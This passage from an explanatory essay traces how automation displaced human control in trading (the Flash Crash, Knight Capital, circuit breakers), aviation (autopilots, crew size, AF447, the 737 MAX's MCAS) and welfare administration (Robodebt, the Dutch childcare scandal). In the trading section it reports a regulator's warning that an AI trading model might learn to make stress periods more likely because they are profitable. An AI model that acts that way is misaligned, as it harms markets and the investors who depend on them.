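Trading also moved to venues where outsiders see less of it. In September 2009, 36% of US share volume traded off the registered exchanges, and by early 2025 about half did.

### The case for automation

Investors gained a lot from these steps. Angel, Harris and Spatt (2010), in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, found that brokers' commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices had fallen, and that more shares were on offer at the best price. The market had handled the financial crisis of 2008 without the breakdowns of 1987. Knight Capital, a large electronic trading firm, commissioned the paper and supplied much of its data, although the authors kept control of the content.

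These trends do not prove that computers caused the improvement, because decimal prices and new competition arrived at about the same time. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) had a better test. In 2003 the NYSE began to publish updated quotes automatically, for some stocks before others. The new system made algorithms more useful, and the staggered introduction let the researchers compare stocks that had it with stocks that did not yet have it. More algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. But the researchers studied a period of generally rising prices, and they cautioned that the benefit might not hold in a turbulent market.

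Angel and his co-authors raised a similar worry in February 2010, ten weeks before a computer-generated meltdown occurred. They described a market with "little human interaction or real-time oversight" and pointed out that no market-wide system could deal with such a meltdown as it happened.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* reports that the Dow was down 9.2% at one point on the afternoon of May 6. It recovered most of the loss before the close. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) later studied every account that traded the contract that day.

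At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. According to the regulators' joint report, the company had once made a sale of this size partly by hand, with algorithms that also took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about twenty minutes on May 6.

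The algorithm's rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency firms bought at first, but they hold very little for long, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

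Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts, which had handled about 34% of the volume over the previous three days. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups' combined capacity was less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

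By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trades for five seconds, though traders and their programs could still enter or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

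This could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the usual relationship between high-frequency accounts' trading and prices did not change during the crash. The firms had designed their programs to keep holdings small, and the programs did so. But the study covers only completed trades, so it cannot show how many buy orders firms withdrew.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

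The disaster at Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, began with a faulty installation. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when the firm stopped using a piece of code but left it on its servers. The code sent small orders until it had filled a customer's larger one. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the completed shares to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. If reactivated, the old code would no longer stop when the customer's order was filled.

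In July 2012 Knight installed new software on the eight servers that routed its orders. A technician missed one server, which kept its old code, and no procedure required a second person to check. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on that old code. From about 8 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

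After the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders set off the old code on the eighth server, and it sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes. Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million. Staff could see a huge position building up in one account, but that account mixed trades from several sources and they could not tell where the trades came from. They tried removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there as well.

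Knight had assigned the account a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The firm had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. People at Knight still had the authority to stop the trading, but they had to work out what was wrong while the system kept sending orders.

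### Normalized deviance or a shifting baseline?

The overall growth of automated trading does not fit normalization of deviance, because automation was close to being the standard. In 1975 Congress told the SEC to help build a national market linked by technology, and regulators later rewrote rules that hindered this. The NYSE broke no rule when it lost most of its volume to faster rivals.

One older standard lost its force without anyone violating it. Specialists had obligations to the market, and a former trading executive told InvestmentNews that a specialist who failed to meet them "got canned". High-frequency firms largely replaced the specialists but did not take on their obligations. In January 2010 the SEC asked whether these firms' orders were "phantom liquidity" that would disappear when investors most needed it. Officials had therefore noticed the change, but by May they had not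 decided how to respond.

This looks more like a shifting baseline. Anyone who started work on a trading desk in 2009 found a market where small orders took under a second and computers handled most of the volume. A trader from 1990 would have found that astonishing. Angel and colleagues write that computerized trading made many people nervous, especially those who remembered the crash of 1987. They attribute the worry to a lack of understanding of the new systems, but a shifting baseline would also make people who had lived through 1987 more nervous than those who had not. This evidence is weak without a survey of traders of different ages to compare with the records.

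Knight, by contrast, broke a rule. The market access rule, which the SEC proposed in January 2010 and adopted that November, required brokers to have controls to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate from the first day it had to comply, in July 2011. Three months later, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

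NASA's staff had also repaired damage from falling foam without correcting the cause. But Knight's managers seem never to have knowingly accepted the danger in the order router. Their compliance review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, then concluded that the firm already met the rule. Poor engineering and a superficial review explain most of what happened, and only the narrow response to the earlier loss resembles normalization of deviance.

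### Trading halts and their reference prices

Within two weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a plan to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far. The permanent version, called Limit Up-Limit Down, began in 2013. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

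A second set of halts covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These halts stopped trading four times in March 2020.

The reference price for a single stock follows the market, whereas the reference for the whole market stays fixed until the next morning. Suppose every stock lost 1% of its value each minute. Each would stay within its 5% band, because it would be only about 3% below its recent average, yet it would lose about 45% in an hour. The market-wide halt would stop the same decline within about eight minutes.

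The moving reference lets a stock settle at a new price after real news without repeated halts. It also works well for catching a sudden error, such as an order typed with too many zeros. The previous day's close is better for catching a steady fall within one day, but it also resets each day. A market that fell 6% a day would lose 46% in ten days without reaching the first limit.

Both kinds of halt work automatically, as did the five-second pause in the Flash Crash. The market access rule also relies on software to block orders before they leave a broker. Regulators asked people to set limits in advance and used machines to enforce them, rather than putting a person back in charge of each trade. This is itself a form of delegation, but it can still protect human control if the limits are sensible and someone checks that they work. Knight had a limit, but had not connected it to any system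 that could enforce it.

### AI in trading and the way back

Most of the programs in these events followed rules that people had written. Newer systems can learn a strategy from data, so their owners may not know in advance how they will react to a crisis. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and so make a shock worse. It also said a model might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely.

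These warnings describe what could happen, and regulators still know little about how much firms rely on such systems. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance. One obstacle was the lack of agreed definitions, which had also made high-frequency trading hard to measure. Without dated figures like those the SEC had for 2005 and 2009, later observers will have trouble telling how much has changed.

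People can still stop a market or disconnect a trading firm, but taking over the trading themselves would be much harder. In 2009 NYSE-listed stocks already traded an average of about 940 times a second during the trading day, far more than people on a floor could handle. A manual market would need fewer and larger trades, thousands of newly trained staff and probably much wider gaps between buying and selling prices. Society might well be able to bear those changes, so automated trading is not clearly a loss of control, but each step toward automation has made it harder to reverse.

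The NYSE closed its floor for two months in 2020 because of the pandemic, and electronic trading continued without it. No large exchange has tried the reverse, switching off the computers and trading by hand. A firm that disconnects a faulty program today can stop its losses, but it will usually need another program to finish its customers' orders.

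## Cockpit automation and what remains the pilot's decision

Every large airliner still carries at least two pilots who can fly it by hand, whereas stock exchanges no longer have enough people to take over the trading. Even so, airlines have handed many tasks to machines over the past century. Some of these changes followed public argument and others happened inside a single company, so aviation is a rare case in which we can examine what difference it makes to decide openly.

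The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in Paris in 1914, raising his hands to show he was not touching the controls. Early autopilots held the course and height that a pilot had chosen, and the pilot could switch them off at any time. Automatic landing was a bigger step, because a fault close to the ground leaves almost no time to take over. British regulators therefore decided in advance to allow no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, roughly a tenth of the rate for landings by pilots. The Trident airliner had three autopilot channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third. In June 1965 a Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers, at London's Heathrow airport.

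### Removing the flight engineer

Large airliners once had a third cockpit crew member, the flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. From 1948, US rules required one on any airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload and approved the DC-9 for two pilots. The Boeing 737 followed in 1967. Pilots' unions resisted, and Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that United Airlines had to fly its 737s with three-person cockpit crews until 1981.

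The dispute reached a crisis after the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for two-pilot crews in August 1980. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, a deal with the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) averted a walkout and led to a presidential task force. President Reagan gave its three members 120 days. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits and commissioned their own analysis of 230 accidents between 1971 and 1980.

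ALPA argued that a third person relieved the pilots at busy moments and could watch for other aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had reduced the work, and that a bored third person could be a distraction. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, found that the accident record could not settle the matter:

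| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of the gap in the first row. In the other two rows, the crew size with the better record depends on whether one measures by departures or hours. The task force preferred departures, because most accidents happen near airports, but it called the overall records "statistically indistinguishable". It concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person.

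Some evidence favoured larger crews. In 37% of reported near collisions that three-person crews had noticed in time, the third person saw the other aircraft first. The task force gave this little weight because the reports were voluntary and unverified. Pilots' opinions did not help much either, because those used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to two saw no difference. Each group seems to have taken its own crew size as the baseline.

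The task force was also partly approving steps others had already taken, since two-pilot jets made 42% of US airline passenger departures in 1980. Those steps gave it evidence from more than 19 million departures. But the accepted way of measuring workload compared each new aircraft with an earlier one, and the maker of the DC-9-80 conceded that its analysis left out mental workload. Many small changes could pass a series of such comparisons without anyone assessing their combined effect. McLucas and colleagues urged the FAA to hire software experts and develop procedures for monitoring changes to aircraft software.

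### Computers that overrule people

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, limited what pilots could command. Its computers process the pilot's sidestick movements and normally prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or stalling (losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). Pilots can therefore pull the stick all the way back in an emergency without stalling. On the Boeing 777, by contrast, a pilot who pulls hard enough can override the limits. Existing rules did not cover protections like Airbus's, so regulators wrote special conditions for them.

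The limits occasionally have drawbacks. When an A320 lost thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River in New York in January 2009, its software slightly restricted how far the captain could raise the nose just before touchdown. The software also kept the aircraft from stalling, and everyone survived.

The instructions of a collision-avoidance system called TCAS came to take precedence over those of air traffic controllers. TCAS detects nearby aircraft by radio and can direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The FAA chose it in June 1981, nine days before the task force reported, and it took over part of the lookout duty that ALPA had wanted a third person to perform.

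On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, who was working alone, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo pilots followed TCAS and the Russians followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Airlines had used the system for years without a clear, shared rule for what pilots should do when it conflicted with a controller. The same conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners in January 2001, but the International Civil Aviation Organization did not make clear until 2003 that pilots must follow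 TCAS even if a controller says the opposite.

### Air France 447

Protections like the A320's depend on accurate data. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and stalled.

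The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never said aloud that they were in a stall. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid and the warning returned. The captain came back but could not work out what was happening either. The speed readings had been wrong for less than a minute, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

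French investigators found that the co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, which also raised questions about pilots' manual skills in general. Airbus and the regulators had treated the fault as one that a crew could manage, and more than a dozen earlier crews seemed to confirm this by landing safely after similar faults. This is close to normalization of deviance, although Air France had begun replacing the airspeed probes just before the accident. The automation had also changed the pilots' job, though its good record made the change hard to notice. Normally they hardly needed to guard against a stall, but when the speed data failed they had to do so immediately, at night and amid confusing alarms.

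### How MCAS gained power

One system on the Boeing 737 MAX gained authority during development, while many of the people responsible for checking it knew little about the change. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, is very critical of Boeing but quotes extensively from the company's own records.

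The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In certain steep manoeuvres, pilots felt the control column slacken, although the rules required its resistance to increase smoothly. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a large surface on the tail.

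MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It worked only at high speed, when a hard turn or pull-up produced strong g-forces and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, two senior managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. Boeing dropped the g-force condition because slow flight does not produce strong g-forces. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now set off the more powerful system.

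Boeing's engineers asked many of the right questions. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his adjustments, another engineer wrote that he did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Participants in a meeting that month considered a false sensor reading and concluded that there was "No need to redesign". The minutes described MCAS as "small in comparison" with other systems' reactions to the fault.

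These judgments relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for. Yet in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the FAA received it. Under FAA guidance, no single failed part should be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing gave the fault a less serious rating that did not require a second sensor, so the design relied heavily on pilots reacting quickly when it should have had a backup.

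Pilots did not know about MCAS, so they could not prepare for it. According to notes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, calling MCAS a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", and the company decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system. About three hours after the managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

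The FAA had meanwhile delegated much of its checking to Boeing. It authorizes some Boeing employees to approve work on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had handed the company 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It initially kept control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but gave Boeing final approval of both in the months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators, including its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. That is compatible with the finding by an international panel of regulators that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments that went to disconnected groups. This fragmentation is a good example of structural secrecy, but the 2013 notes and Boeing's later admission show that people also deliberately hid the system's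 importance.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer motor, which probably saved the aircraft. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft without him or any record of what he had done. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November, but on March 10, 2019, the system brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157 people. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide.

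Boeing already had a more cautious design to compare it with. It had built an earlier version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling aircraft, and the changes that regulators later required made the MAX more like it:

| | KC-46 | 737 MAX in 2017 | 737 MAX after the grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time | Two |
| Response to a continuing high reading | Acts once | Acts repeatedly | Acts once |
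| How pilots can overcome it | Pull back on the column | Cut power to the stabilizer motor | Pull back on the column |

NASA's staff grew used to seal damage that they had seen on real flights, whereas Boeing had no record of MCAS failing harmlessly in service. Its engineers accepted each change because it looked minor beside the existing design. The chief project engineer was best placed to judge the total change, but approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor.

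### What the accident record supports

Flying has become far safer while automation has expanded. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimated the worldwide risk of dying in an accident or attack at one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by about 97%, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

Automation is only part of the reason flying became safer, because engines, weather forecasts, training and accident investigation improved too. Airbus reports far fewer loss-of-control accidents per flight for airliners with envelope protection than for the previous generation, but it sells such aircraft, and newer aircraft may also differ in who flies them and where. Still, most of the steps toward automation were probably justified, because if most had made flying more dangerous, other improvements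 would have had to outweigh the harm for decades.

There is less evidence on whether airlines could take those decisions back. Modern cockpits have no flight engineer's panel, and few people now train for the job. Restoring the third crew member would require new aircraft or extensive rebuilding, although airlines could survive the expense.

### One pilot in the cockpit

Manufacturers and airlines have more recently proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two versions. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested, and in single-pilot operations, the flight would have only one pilot.

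The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes the first version partly because it expects the industry to treat it as a step towards the second. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions, goes further on its campaign page *Safety Starts With 2*: "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." These are slippery slope arguments, and the unions have jobs to protect. The step from the first version to the second is plausible, though, because a system that could monitor a lone pilot in the cruise would supply much of what airlines need to remove the second pilot. The claim that control towers would follow needs a separate argument.

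According to FLYER, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the research. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes its simulator experiments, which tested workload, awareness and decision-making in normal flight and emergencies. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the study's conclusion that researchers could not currently show the cruise proposal to be as safe as normal operations. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the unsolved problems, including drowsiness, sudden illness and the loss of a second person to catch mistakes.

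AFM's headline overstates the result. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* says in a disclaimer that it gives the contractor's opinion, and the agency paused its work on new rules but did not permanently ban eMCOs or SiPOs. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA will reconsider once developers have built and tested "smart cockpit" systems that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide an independent safety backup. Such systems may not be far off. Developers demonstrated AI for cockpits in Cologne in September 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for different uses of AI.

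That same month, the FAA ended single-pilot flying for some Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions of the exemption that had allowed it (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemption was 40 years old and affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). A step toward fewer pilots can therefore be reversed after decades, at least when the aircraft still has a second pilot's seat and the regulator can still require someone in it.

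Neither Reagan's task force nor EASA had data that could prove which crew size was safer, yet they reached opposite decisions. The task force approved two-pilot crews in 1981 because no difference in safety had been proven, while EASA stopped the move to one pilot in 2025 because equivalent safety had not been proven. By 1981, airlines had flown with two pilots for years, but large airliners have no comparable record with one. Researchers can gather some evidence without the risk of single-pilot airline flights. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a NASA and FAA study that compared crew arrangements to measure what human pilots contribute.

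In both cases, an open process made somebody state what counted as safe enough and answer informed opponents. It also left a public record for judging the next proposal. The FAA had a similar, less public tool when it certified the MAX. Its staff wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft that needed special attention, but none specifically on MCAS, a major change that Boeing had presented as minor. The international panel believed that the FAA would probably have required a paper on it if its technical staff had fully understood the system, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls.

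## Automated welfare decisions: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

After Australia and the Netherlands changed how they looked for welfare overpayments, both governments wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people for years. Official inquiries later reconstructed how it happened. People who depended on these payments had much less say in the changes than airline pilots, who had unions to argue for them when regulators considered automating part of their work.

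### How Robodebt worked

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, compared these reports with yearly income figures from the tax office. Before 2015, staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply details of each wage payment.

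The Robodebt scheme replaced this process. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department began to treat the tax office's figure as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. If the recipient did not reply or could not supply acceptable details, a computer divided the income evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department demanded the difference, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

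The department went back about five years, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It wanted nearly all of the process to happen online, so staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. Some people logged on and confirmed that the yearly income figure was right, as the letter asked, but nobody had warned them that the department would then average it.

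An example with round numbers, not the actual Australian rates, shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a student's benefit is $500 a fortnight. She can earn $200 a fortnight without losing any of it, and she loses 50 cents for each dollar she earns above that. She studies for 16 fortnights, earns nothing and reports this truthfully. She then stops claiming and works for the other ten fortnights of the year at $1,300 each, earning $13,000. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is $500 a fortnight.

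| During the 16 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $350 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $2,400 |

With the penalty, she is billed $2,640 but owes nothing. The same bill would have been right for someone who earned $500 every fortnight and hid it, and the yearly figure cannot distinguish the two cases. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, writes in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

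The department had evidence of this problem before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, Robodebt was close to level 6, where the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. On the scale, the person with the veto is the machine's operator, but under Robodebt it was the person accused of owing money, who might have moved house, lost the payslips or never seen the letter.

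### How far the scheme spread

In its 2015 budget, the government included Robodebt in a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. About 60% of the 2,600 people in the first trials did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed. The department still expanded the scheme in July 2015, with staff handling the cases, and began to move it online a year later. By September 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases it used to investigate in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those whose cases the online system had handled.

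After a public outcry that summer, the department changed the scheme's name and required staff to take a manual step before averaging income. This put a person back into the process but kept the rule that caused the errors. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66% of debts. Services Australia, which replaced the department, lists four versions of the scheme under different names between 2015 and 2019.

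The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and closed the scheme in June 2020. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judge put the unlawful debts at at least $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's totals, based on refunds and cancelled debts, are slightly lower.

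Robodebt also failed to save money. The government had predicted savings of $4.77 billion over successive budgets, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of $565 million. The harm to people is harder to measure. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves gave evidence, and the Royal Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

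A first class action settled in 2021 for about $112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. Many can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, which the court expected them to receive by February 2027. Individual assessments will take until about July 2028.

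### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved more complicated software than Robodebt and a much harsher rule. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to show later what they had paid for care. The Dutch tax authority read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years.

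From 2013, the tax authority also used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year.

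Investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud could also stop the benefits of the parents who used it before establishing that any particular parent had done anything wrong. In 2014, they did this to hundreds of families who used an agency in Eindhoven.

A parliamentary committee exposed much of this in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. Parliament then set up a second inquiry to explain why the scandal had happened. In a speech presenting the results, its chair, van Nispen (2024), asked how fighting fraud could have turned into a ruthless hunt for fraudsters.

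*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 report, concluded that all three branches of government had failed. Parliament had passed badly designed laws and left some of their faults in place for almost two decades. Officials had stopped distinguishing between fraud and mistakes, so someone who filled in a form wrongly could be labelled a "fraudster". The government had also cut budgets and counted recovered benefits as income from fighting fraud, which gave agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

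The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognized as a victim. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the end of 2023, when applications closed. Assessing the claims of those who lost more than €30,000 has taken years. The 2024 inquiry warned that the conditions behind the scandal were still in place.

### Warnings handled one at a time

Officials in both countries received many warnings that a whole practice was wrong, but they usually dealt only with the immediate person or problem and continued the practice.

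| Warning | How officials responded |
|---|---|
| **Australia** | |
| Most people in the 2015 trials did not reply | Staff drafted a briefing for the head of the department, but a manager said it would not go to her |
| Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, said in 2016 and 2017 that the process could not establish debts properly | Her concerns reached the head of the department, who did not engage with them |
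| The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare charity, objected to averaging and the burden of proof in December 2016 | The minister improved some practical details but left both in place |
| A tribunal ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt | The department did not appeal, followed the tribunal's directions for that person and kept averaging other people's income |
| Families linked suicides to the scheme | The department reviewed individual cases but not the scheme as a whole |
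| **The Netherlands** | |
| Parents appealed against having to repay everything | The Council of State rejected the argument in case after case until 2019 |
| A lawyer at the tax authority wrote in March 2017 that it had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them | Managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020 |
| The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the same parents in August 2017 | The government did not pay them until late 2019 |

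Correcting individual cases made the errors look like exceptions. It also satisfied the people most able to fight, while those who never appealed still had to pay. In Australia, the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so someone with a Robodebt could not find out that others had already won with the same argument. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important rulings of this kind and making sure senior officials saw them.

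The warnings also had less effect because different people received them. A speech published by the Dutch House of Representatives (2024) to mark the second inquiry's report said there had certainly been signals, but nobody had acted on them. In Australia, the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and had doubts about averaging, while Human Services ran the scheme and dealt with the tribunal. Human Services should have referred the rulings against averaging to Social Services, but for a long time it did not. This looks like what Vaughan called structural secrecy, although some people in Australia also kept secrets deliberately.

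### Misconduct or normalization?

Vaughan argued that NASA's staff believed they were following the rules and acting safely, but some of the officials behind Robodebt did not believe this about their own conduct.

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a document stating that the scheme would need new legislation. Although the scheme had not changed, the proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet.

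Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman when he investigated the scheme in 2017. Social Services obtained new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort and gave it to him, but withheld the 2014 opinion. When his office asked for earlier advice, officials provided it but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to address their concerns. The Ombudsman's published report did not question whether averaging was legal.

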